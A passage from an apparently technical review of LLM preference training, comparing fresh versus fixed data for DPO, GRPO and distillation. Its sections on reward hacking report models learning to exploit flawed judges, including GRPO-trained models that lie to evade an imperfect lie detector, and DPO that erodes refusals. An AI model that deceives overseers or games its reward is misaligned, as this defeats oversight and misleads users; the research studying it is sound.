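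Tang and colleagues also replaced the loss with SFT on the better response of each pair. Online training still beat offline training on most datasets, but the shuffled online text worked about as well as true online training. This suggests that the order of the data matters most when the loss also lowers the probability of the worse responses. Using larger models, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline training but did not close it.

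Taking at least one response in each pair from the starting model did help. Pairing responses from the starting model with responses from an early online checkpoint worked better than pairing that checkpoint's responses with the final online model's, even though the final model wrote better text. Offline training apparently works better when its first updates use text that the model might write.

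The choice of loss may matter less than whether the training data is freshly sampled. *Humanline* (2025) cites work in which online DPO closed much of the gap with PPO, and other work in which PPO on static data performed about as well as offline DPO.

### Mathematics, code and open-ended writing

*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) separated its results by type of request, which Tang and colleagues did not do. It used DPO to train two 8-billion-parameter models based on Llama 3.1. The training data combined 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback with either the dataset's responses or responses sampled once from the starting model. The same reward model labelled both sets of responses.

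AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and corrects the win rate for answer length. On this benchmark, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own pairs gave a win rate 5.72 percentage points higher on mathematics and 7.02 points higher on coding than training it on outside pairs, but 2.85 points lower on creative writing and 3.29 points lower on personal recommendations. These categories are small parts of a single benchmark, so the direction of each difference is more informative than its size.

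Across the whole benchmark, the differences nearly cancelled out. The model reached 27.3% with its own pairs and 27.9% with outside pairs, but 29.4% with an equal mix of the two. The other model, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, reached 20.6% with the mix, compared with 15.2% with its own pairs and 14.2% with outside pairs.

A likely reason is that a mathematics answer is right or wrong, so comparing a model's own attempts shows which of its methods work. A good story can take many forms, but a model's own samples tend to resemble one another. Li and Khashabi tried to make the samples more varied by raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, or by asking the model for a different answer each time, but both quality and the win rate fell. Keeping only the 40% of outside pairs with the highest rewards improved the mixture further.

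### How good the model already is

Sun and colleagues trained three models for two rounds each, covering all four combinations of fixed and fresh pairs across the rounds. The fixed pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the preference model PairRM labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
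| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then fixed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3, which already had extensive post-training, gained more from fresh pairs every time. Zephyr, which started from SFT alone, did best with fixed pairs followed by fresh ones. Phi-2 did slightly better with fixed pairs, but it barely improved under any combination, so its results are weak evidence.

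Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, a model needs varied examples because its own samples rarely include a good response. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it benefits more from high-quality responses, which it can now generate itself.

To separate the effect of quality from that of freshness, they also trained Zephyr on pairs that Llama-3 had written. In a first round of training, these pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback's more varied pairs. In a second round, after one on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points, more UltraFeedback pairs added 3.0, and Zephyr's own fresh samples added 12.5. Since Zephyr did not write the Llama-3 pairs, much of the second-round benefit seems to come from quality, with freshness adding perhaps 4 points.

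The test for a model's current stage uses a preference model to compare two fresh responses with two fixed ones for each prompt. The developer then trains on whichever source wins more often. Before training, fresh responses won 62% of the comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, which fits the first-round results. The test failed once, after Zephyr had trained for a round on fresh pairs. Zephyr's own responses won 58% of the comparisons, but fixed pairs then helped it more. Two further models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, did better with fixed pairs, as the test predicted.

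The evidence may not require the idea of stages. A simpler explanation is that a model learns more from responses from other sources while they are better than its own. The studies also disagree on how much fresh pairs help. Sun and colleagues found an advantage of 6 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while Li and Khashabi found none overall for its successor, Llama 3.1. The two studies used different judges and different versions of the model, and neither isolates the cause.

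Fresh data can also destabilize training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on fresh samples can cause large drops in performance. Sun and colleagues saw a similar drop with another loss, SLiC-HF, when they trained Llama-3 on fixed pairs and then on fresh ones. The model's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% in the second round.

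### When the chosen response becomes less probable

Suppose the probability of the chosen response doubles during training and that of the rejected response halves. The difference between their log ratios is then $\log 4$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. If the chosen response instead falls to half its original probability and the rejected one to an eighth, the difference and the loss are the same, but the model has become less likely to give the answer that the judge preferred.

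*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is common. Tang and colleagues saw the chosen responses in their dataset lose probability in all their runs, with the largest drops in the offline runs. The harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. If it moves to a paraphrase of the chosen response, little changes.

Probability can also move to the opposite answer. Razin and colleagues trained models on single prompts whose correct response was one word. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

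This happens because of how a model represents words. It computes a vector for the current prefix and scores each token by the inner product of that vector and the token's own vector. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. Training on a pair moves the prefix vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels out in the subtraction.

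A toy example with two coordinates shows the effect. Let the first coordinate stand for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.2, 1). Moving the prefix vector by "No" minus "Never", which is (0.2, −1), changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, "No" by −0.2 and "Yes" by +0.2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both. In a real model the token vectors change too, which directly raises the chosen token's score, though not always enough to offset the drop.

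For whole responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \|H_c\|^2$$

Here $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the prefix vectors along the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. In experiments that trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, higher scores led to larger drops in the probability of the chosen responses, while low scores led to increases. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

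### Training to refuse that led to compliance

The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and tried to make two chat models refuse more of them. The models themselves wrote a pair of responses to each request. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers then ran DPO on this fixed set of pairs.

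Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out test requests. The models were trained only to refuse, with no competing goal such as staying helpful.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO therefore mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal over another, and probability shifted from refusals in general to compliant answers. Training only on pairs of two compliant answers also lowered the refusal rate.

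Three changes prevented the fall:

- The researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusals fell again.
- They added an SFT term for the chosen response to the loss. This raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
- They used the benchmark's own pairs, which came from a range of other models and carried human labels.

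Training on the model's own responses therefore did the damage here, and using outside responses avoided it. But the researchers sampled the pairs only once. If they had kept sampling as the model began to comply, more pairs would have contained both a refusal and a compliant answer, and a judge that favoured refusals would have steered the model back towards refusing. Online DPO might have limited the damage in this way, though this experiment doesn't test that.

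### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, identify another cause of displacement, which depends on how probable the rejected response was to begin with. It follows from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for all tokens into probabilities. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that pushes down token $r$ changes the score $z_v$ of each token $v$ by

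$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,(\pi(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = r])$$

where the last term is 1 for the rejected token and 0 for all others. Every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the favourite gains most. The table applies one large step, with $\eta = 1$, to a model that is too ready to refuse the cleaning question. It includes only the push on the rejected token, not the pull on the chosen one.

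| First word | Before | After pushing down "Mix" | After pushing down "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I can't help") | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| "Never" | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| "Bleach" | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| "Mix" | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

"Mix" had a probability of only 1%, but pushing it down moved more than 6 percentage points from "Never" to the refusal. Ren and Sutherland call this shift towards the most likely word the squeezing effect. Pushing down "I", which the model often writes, instead raised the probability of all the other words. The squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected token is improbable and the model is already confident, and both conditions are common when the rejected response was not written by the model being trained.

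They tested this on small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 5,000 pairs from public datasets. During offline DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all became less probable. To find out where the probability went, they recorded the model's most probable next token at each position in a chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Training was concentrating probability on what the model was already likely to write, which may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

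Their remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO lowers their probability. Training on the rejected responses made the model worse at first, and before DPO it won only 47% of comparisons with the ordinary recipe, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

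Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), points out that fresh sampling has a similar effect, because a model is unlikely to write a response to which it assigns very low probability. But two samples from one model are also likely to resemble each other, and Razin and colleagues found this similarity dangerous. Fresh pairs thus reduce the squeezing effect but make displacement through similarity more likely, unless the developer selects pairs whose responses clearly differ.

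Other researchers try to control the push itself. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, traces the problem to rejected responses that the model already ranks far below the chosen ones, because DPO's shrinking factor doesn't suppress their gradients enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes an optimizer that avoids steps in directions where the loss curves steeply. Removing the push altogether might be a mistake, since *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that the push may help DPO generalize better than SFT.

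### Win rates and safety scores

The AlpacaEval results are win rates, which measure how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to ordinary requests over a baseline model's. Tang and colleagues' harmlessness results are also win rates and don't show whether a model resists a deliberate attack, so a model can improve on such measures while becoming less safe.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 pairs from various sources. With ordinary prompts, the source hardly affected scores on knowledge and reasoning tests. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, averaged between 0.56 and 0.58 whatever the source. With safety prompts, the differences were large. The table shows, for three of the models, the share of 100 harmful requests that received a fully harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4o.

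| Source of the pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own best and worst responses | 16% | 3% | 29% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| The dataset's human-labelled pairs | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| GPT-4o's response chosen, the model's own rejected | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| The dataset's chosen response, the model's own rejected | 64% | 56% | 68% |

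The model's own pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models. The comparison with the last two rows is not quite fair, because a reward model selected the best and worst responses in the first two rows, while responses in the last two were ranked only by their source. The pool of 11 models is a cleaner comparison, and the advantage over it is smaller and depends on the measure. When the researchers counted a response as harmful if it lacked a standard refusal phrase, the pool did better than the model's own pairs for five of the six models and tied on the sixth.

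Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results with GPT-4o's responses to a shortcut. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly. The model could therefore lower the loss by recognizing GPT-4o's style, without learning anything about harm. The researchers could not identify the features responsible. Matching the lengths of the responses, removing stray formatting and matching relevance to the prompt all left the attack rate at about half or higher.

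These results seem to contradict those of Razin and colleagues, whose models became less safe when trained on their own pairs. One difference is that Wang and colleagues paired the best and worst of several responses, whereas Razin and colleagues took only two responses, which were usually both refusals. The attack rate in Wang and colleagues' experiments was lowest when the classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses moderately well. A model learns little about safety from a pair of almost identical responses, but if the two differ in every superficial respect, it can learn those differences instead.

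## Training on fresh samples when the judge makes mistakes

Training on fresh samples raises the probability of whatever the judge scores highest, so it also searches for bad answers that the judge overrates. An overrated answer becomes more common each time training rewards it, whereas the number of such answers in a fixed dataset never changes. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that GRPO with an imperfect lie detector could produce a model that lied in more than 85% of its answers. DPO on fixed pairs kept that rate under 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy, though the source of the data may explain only part of the difference.

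### How repeated sampling finds an overrated answer

Suppose half of a model's answers to the cleaning question are good. The judge gives good answers 1 point and bad answers 0, except that it gives 2 points to bad answers that call a dangerous mixture safe but cite an official-sounding source. These overrated answers are one in fifty of the bad answers, or 1% of all answers.

A fixed dataset of 1,000 random pairs from this model would contain about 10 in which the judge prefers the overrated answer to a good one, and about 490 in which it prefers a good answer to an ordinary bad one. DPO could still learn the error from those 10 pairs, especially over many passes, but their number would not grow.

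In GRPO, a group of 8 responses has about an 8% chance of containing the overrated answer. If it appears alongside four good answers and three ordinary bad ones, its advantage is +1.89, compared with +0.38 for each good answer, so the update pushes it up five times as hard. The table shows a simplified version of the training that follows. Each round doubles an answer's probability for every point of its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

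| Round | Good | Ordinary bad | Overrated bad | Groups of 8 with an overrated answer | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 8% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 78% | 10% | 12% | 66% | 1.03 |
| 6 | 44% | 1% | 56% | Over 99% | 1.55 |
| 10 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 100% | 1.95 |

The judge's average score rises throughout, but the share of good answers peaks in round 3 and then collapses. If the overrated answer starts out rarer, the collapse still happens, only later, as long as the model samples that answer at all. Making it 10,000 times rarer would add only about 13 rounds.

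OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case in real products. OpenAI trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality, using a reward that unintentionally favoured creature metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to be higher for outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other outputs on the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

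The habit also spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI later found many examples containing these words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and describes a feedback loop in which rewarded rollouts become SFT data. On-policy training can amplify a judge's error, and the next model can then pick it up from a fixed dataset.

### A reward model trained on older text

Because a reward model usually learns from older responses, the language model can be training entirely on-policy while its judge relies on off-policy data.

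Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the consequences. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and supplied the "true" score. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against these smaller judges. The smaller judges' scores kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

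$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant $\alpha$ reflects the initial gains, and $\beta$ how quickly they fade. The true score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and training beyond that point makes the model worse. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

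The true score also rose and then fell with best-of-$N$ sampling, which does not train the language model. Searching through enough responses is therefore sufficient to exploit a judge's mistakes.

If a judge's scores contain random noise, some responses score highest partly by luck, so the true gain is smaller than the gain in score. In Gao and colleagues' simple model of this effect, however, the true score keeps rising. They attribute falls in the true score mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

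DPO also has this problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula described DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score. A model can overfit the preferences in a fixed dataset without sampling any new responses.

More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that is roughly proportional to

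$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the judge and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Ignoring constants, 1,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 7, and a million support about 14. A thousand times more data therefore raises the greatest possible gain by only about 41%. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the formula explained at least 97% of the variation. But the tests used best-of-$N$ sampling and a method that reweights the starting model's responses. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from the text its judge has seen.

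### Updating the judge during training

The most direct remedy is to collect new judgements on the current model's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, and using a new reward model in each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the true score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four.

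*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with a small language model, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, the true score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive beyond that point, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds and the judge still had exploitable errors. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest. Restarting the language model from its original checkpoint each round was safest, because training with a new judge often failed to repair a model that had already exploited an old one.

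New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the old ones. They give each pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

If the current model is three times as likely as the starting model to write each response in a pair, that pair counts nine times. When a reward model can't match human preferences everywhere, this weighting makes it fit them more closely on the kind of text the current model writes. But reweighting can't add missing judgements, so if the old data contains no example of the overrated cleaning answer, there is no pair to give more weight.

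On a summarization task, this method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average win rate from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. At each stage, Ackermann and colleagues also replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest version of the language model, which may account for much of the improvement. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with the updated reference 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. The weights were also much closer to 1 than the formula implies, because the researchers raised each one to the power of 0.001 to stop a few pairs from dominating. This turns a weight of 9 into about 1.002.

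Their results also suggest that fresh sampling is worth the risk only when there are enough labelled comparisons. DPO did better than the online methods with few comparisons and worse with more. One would expect this if searching against a poorly trained judge mostly finds the judge's errors.

Other methods update the judge without new labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, train a reward model on the current language model's responses. They treat a response as good if the reward model scores it above its own expected score for the prompt, and as bad if the score is below that. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, compared with 76.4% after further training on old preference data. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also give the reward model access to the language model's internal activations,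 and report win rates 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval 2.

Such updates may sharpen distinctions that the judge already makes correctly, but they are less likely to fix a confident mistake. In the cleaning example, the judge would score the dangerous answer as good, and training on that score would reinforce the error.

### Training with an imperfect lie detector

Cundy and Gleave built a judge with a known flaw to see whether training would exploit it. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples written by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each contains background information, a question and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the background. In one example, an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. A company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

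The detector was a simple classifier that read the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they went on to train. The setup assumes that ordinary labellers prefer a lie if they don't know it is one, and that an expert reviews every answer the detector flags. The researchers simulated these judgements with three reward values:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | +2 |
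| Truthful answer | +1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

They used these values to choose the preferred answer in each pair at random, so that an undetected lie was preferred to the truth about 73% of the time. DPO trained directly on these pairs. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model on the pairs and then used it to score fresh samples.

If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector receives an average reward of $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$. When the detector catches 70% of lies, the average is −0.1, well below the +1 for telling the truth. But a lie that the detector misses always receives a higher reward than a truthful answer.

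Models trained with GRPO exploited this flaw. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, GPT-4o rated more than 85% of their answers deceptive. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with human labels 91% of the time. In one run with a detector that caught 57% of lies, the model lied on 93 of 100 test prompts. With DPO, the deception rate rose only gradually as the detector became less accurate.

A more accurate detector and a stronger KL penalty each reduced lying in models trained with GRPO. After training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, the model lied on only 8 of 100 prompts. With a detector that caught about 70%, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the KL penalty was weak, but the deception rate fell towards zero as the researchers strengthened the penalty. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90%. Cundy and Gleave suggest this is because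 the labels then contained too few rewarded lies for the reward model to learn from.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Training the reward model on the exact reward values made it better at predicting which lies would earn +2. GRPO then needed a detector that caught roughly 15 percentage points more lies before it produced an honest model. Learning wrong labels more accurately can therefore make the outcome worse.

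The cleaning example shows why the KL penalty can have such a sharp effect. The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective gives the overrated answer with a probability of 4% when $\beta = 1$, 52% when $\beta = 0.25$ and over 99% when $\beta = 0.1$. These values of $\beta$ aren't comparable with those in the lie-detector study, where the rewards had a different scale. The penalty helps only if the reference model is mostly honest, as it was in that study.

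### Why DPO stayed more honest

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference mainly to exploration. GRPO samples eight answers to each question and reinforces those that score best, so the model can learn which lies succeed. DPO uses one fixed pair of answers per question, so the model has to generalize from other examples to predict what the detector will miss. They recommend off-policy algorithms for training with a lie detector.

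The model trained with DPO may also have stayed honest because DPO optimized less effectively. DPO's loss is derived from the same KL-penalized objective, so if undetected lies get the highest reward, a model that DPO trained all the way to the optimal policy would lie too.

The starting model gave deceptive answers to about 22% of test questions, so a rate just under 25% could mean that DPO had changed its honesty very little. DPO did better with more accurate detectors, with a deception rate of 15% in one run where the detector caught 82% of lies. Even with a detector that caught 70%, the truthful answer was preferred in most pairs. DPO seems to have learned this general preference for truthful answers, while GRPO found the cases where deceptive answers were preferred.

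The two training runs also differed in ways unrelated to who wrote the responses:

- GRPO learned from a reward model, which could add errors of its own, while DPO learned directly from the labels.
- The DPO loss included an SFT term for the chosen responses and an allowance for wrong labels. GRPO had a small bonus for varied output, which encourages exploration.
- DPO made two passes over 58,500 pairs, while GRPO trained on 150,000 sampled answers.

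The researchers varied DPO's KL penalty, and deception stayed below 10% even when the penalty was very weak. But they did this only with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, and GRPO was also mostly honest at that detection rate. The result doesn't show what DPO would do with a weak penalty and a poor detector.

The dataset may also have helped DPO. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that every pair contained one truthful and one deceptive answer, whereas real preference data usually pairs responses at random. Many real pairs would contain two truthful answers or two lies, and DPO could not learn directly from those pairs to prefer honesty.

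Running DPO on fresh samples, with GRPO's reward model as the judge, would help separate these explanations. If the DPO-trained model also became deceptive, fresh sampling would be the more likely cause. If it stayed honest after moving as far from the starting model as the GRPO-trained model did, the algorithm or its settings would be the more likely cause.

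## Distillation on the teacher's text and on the student's text

In distillation, the teacher takes the place of a separate judge. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. This method has produced better mathematics results than reinforcement learning at about a tenth of the cost. But the teacher has to score text it would never write itself, and several studies from 2026 found that its scores can be uninformative or reward the wrong thing.

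### The two procedures

In off-policy distillation, a developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them and often throws out the bad answers. The student then trains on the remaining answers, with SFT or by matching the teacher's full probabilities for each token. The teacher finishes its work before training starts, so others can reuse the dataset.

On-policy distillation needs the teacher throughout. Thinking Machines describe one update as follows:

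1. The student answers a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability that the student gave to each token.
2. The software runs the teacher once over each answer. The teacher generates nothing, but this pass gives the probability that it would have assigned to each of the student's tokens.
3. Each token gets a reward, which is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with a positive reward more probable and tokens with a negative reward less probable.

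For a student $\pi_S$ and a teacher $\pi_T$, the reward is

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Averaged over the student's text, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's is the negative reverse KL divergence, so maximizing this reward brings the student closer to the teacher. Subtracting the student's log-probability keeps some variety in the text. If a teacher opens an answer with "Never" 90% of the time and "Bleach" 10% of the time, rewarding the teacher's log-probability alone would train the student to write "Never" every time. With the subtraction, the reward is highest when the student matches the 90/10 split.

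In on-policy distillation, each token is trained only on its own penalty, even if it is a mistake that leads to penalties on later tokens. Thinking Machines tried passing later rewards back to earlier tokens and saw no improvement. Unlike GRPO, the method can also learn from a prompt on which every answer is wrong, because the teacher still gives different tokens different scores.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced neural network distillation in 2015, and Kim and Rush extended it to whole sequences of text a year later. Both versions were off-policy. In 2023, *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal et al.) and *MiniLLM* (Gu et al.) moved the training to text that the student writes. The version above needs very little new code, because a developer can replace the reference model in an existing KL penalty with the teacher.

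### A wrong answer, token by token

Suppose the question is "I buy 3 boxes of 12 eggs and break 4. How many are left?" The correct answer is 32, but the student writes "3 × 12 = 34. 34 − 4 = 30". The probabilities in the table are invented but plausible, and the table omits the full stop.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | 90% | 95% | +0.05 |
| "×" | 95% | 97% | +0.02 |
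| "12" | 98% | 99% | +0.01 |
| "=" | 97% | 98% | +0.01 |
| "34" | 30% | 0.2% | −5.01 |
| "34" | 90% | 80% | −0.12 |
| "−" | 95% | 95% | 0.00 |
| "4" | 97% | 97% | 0.00 |
| "=" | 98% | 98% | 0.00 |
| "30" | 92% | 97% | +0.05 |

Almost all of the penalty falls on the first "34", where the student got the multiplication wrong. The final "30" is also the wrong answer, but it earns a small positive reward because 34 − 4 is 30. Training makes "30" slightly more probable after "34 − 4 =", which does no harm. Once the student stops writing "34" after "3 × 12 =", it will rarely reach "34 − 4 =".

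The penalty on the second "34" depends on how the teacher continues after the student's mistake. This teacher assigns an 80% probability to continuing with the wrong number. A teacher that usually wrote "Wait, that should be 36" instead would penalize the second "34" heavily, and the student would learn to correct itself.

The reward also indicates only that "34" was bad, not that "36" was right. Lowering the probability of "34" substantially raises that of "36" only if "36" was already a strong candidate. In off-policy distillation, the teacher would have written "36", and training would have raised its probability directly.

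### Results in mathematics

The best-known comparison is in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's text and trained it further in two ways. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition problems, and GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
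| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The GPU hours for on-policy distillation don't include training the teacher. Qwen's flagship models went through four stages of post-training, and reinforcement learning alone raised the largest one's AIME'24 score from 70.1% to 85.1%. On-policy distillation uses little compute to copy abilities that a teacher has already gained through such training.

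Thinking Machines got a similar result with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 prompts, with answers from another reasoning model, brought it to 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 updates. They estimate that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the compute used to generate the teacher's answers is counted. The estimate is rough because it extends a trend line far beyond the data.

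Thinking Machines also trained a model with reinforcement learning and then distilled it into the checkpoint it had started from. Distillation reached the same level with 7 to 10 times fewer updates than reinforcement learning. Training on a single mathematics problem, which the student answered 5,120 times, was nearly enough to reach that level. Thinking Machines conclude that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that a student can learn the strategy quickly once a teacher has it.

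On-policy distillation doesn't always beat reinforcement learning. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, compared the two on six mathematics and coding benchmarks. A 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 31.6% after on-policy distillation, against 26.6% for a GRPO-trained model with the same starting point. At 7 billion parameters, GRPO did better, averaging 50.2% against 45.8% for distillation. The GRPO models were public checkpoints, so the two methods didn't get equal amounts of training.

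Several developers have adopted the method since Qwen3. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* lists Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM-5, both from 2026. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) also list the DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi models from the same year.

### More reliable answers, but few new ones

Cui and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation lets a student solve problems it could not solve before. They distilled two teachers into a 1.5-billion-parameter student and sampled 256 answers to each of the 90 problems in the 2024 to 2026 AIME exams. Of the problems the student could already solve at least occasionally, its success rate rose on 91% with one teacher and 84% with the other.

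After further sampling and checks by hand, however, they found no problem that only the distilled student could solve. The original student solved 73 problems at least once, and the distilled versions solved 65 and 63. The original had a slight advantage because it got up to 1,024 attempts at the disputed problems. Both teachers were also trained from the original student with reinforcement learning, so they may have had few new solutions to pass on.

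*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a larger teacher. With one attempt per problem on AIME 2024, distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score from 4.2% to 12.0%. But with 1,024 attempts, the original student solved 70.0% of the problems and the distilled one 53.3%. These figures don't contradict the Qwen team's report that distillation also improved results with 64 attempts, because the distilled student in the newer study was still ahead with that many on two of the four exams tested.

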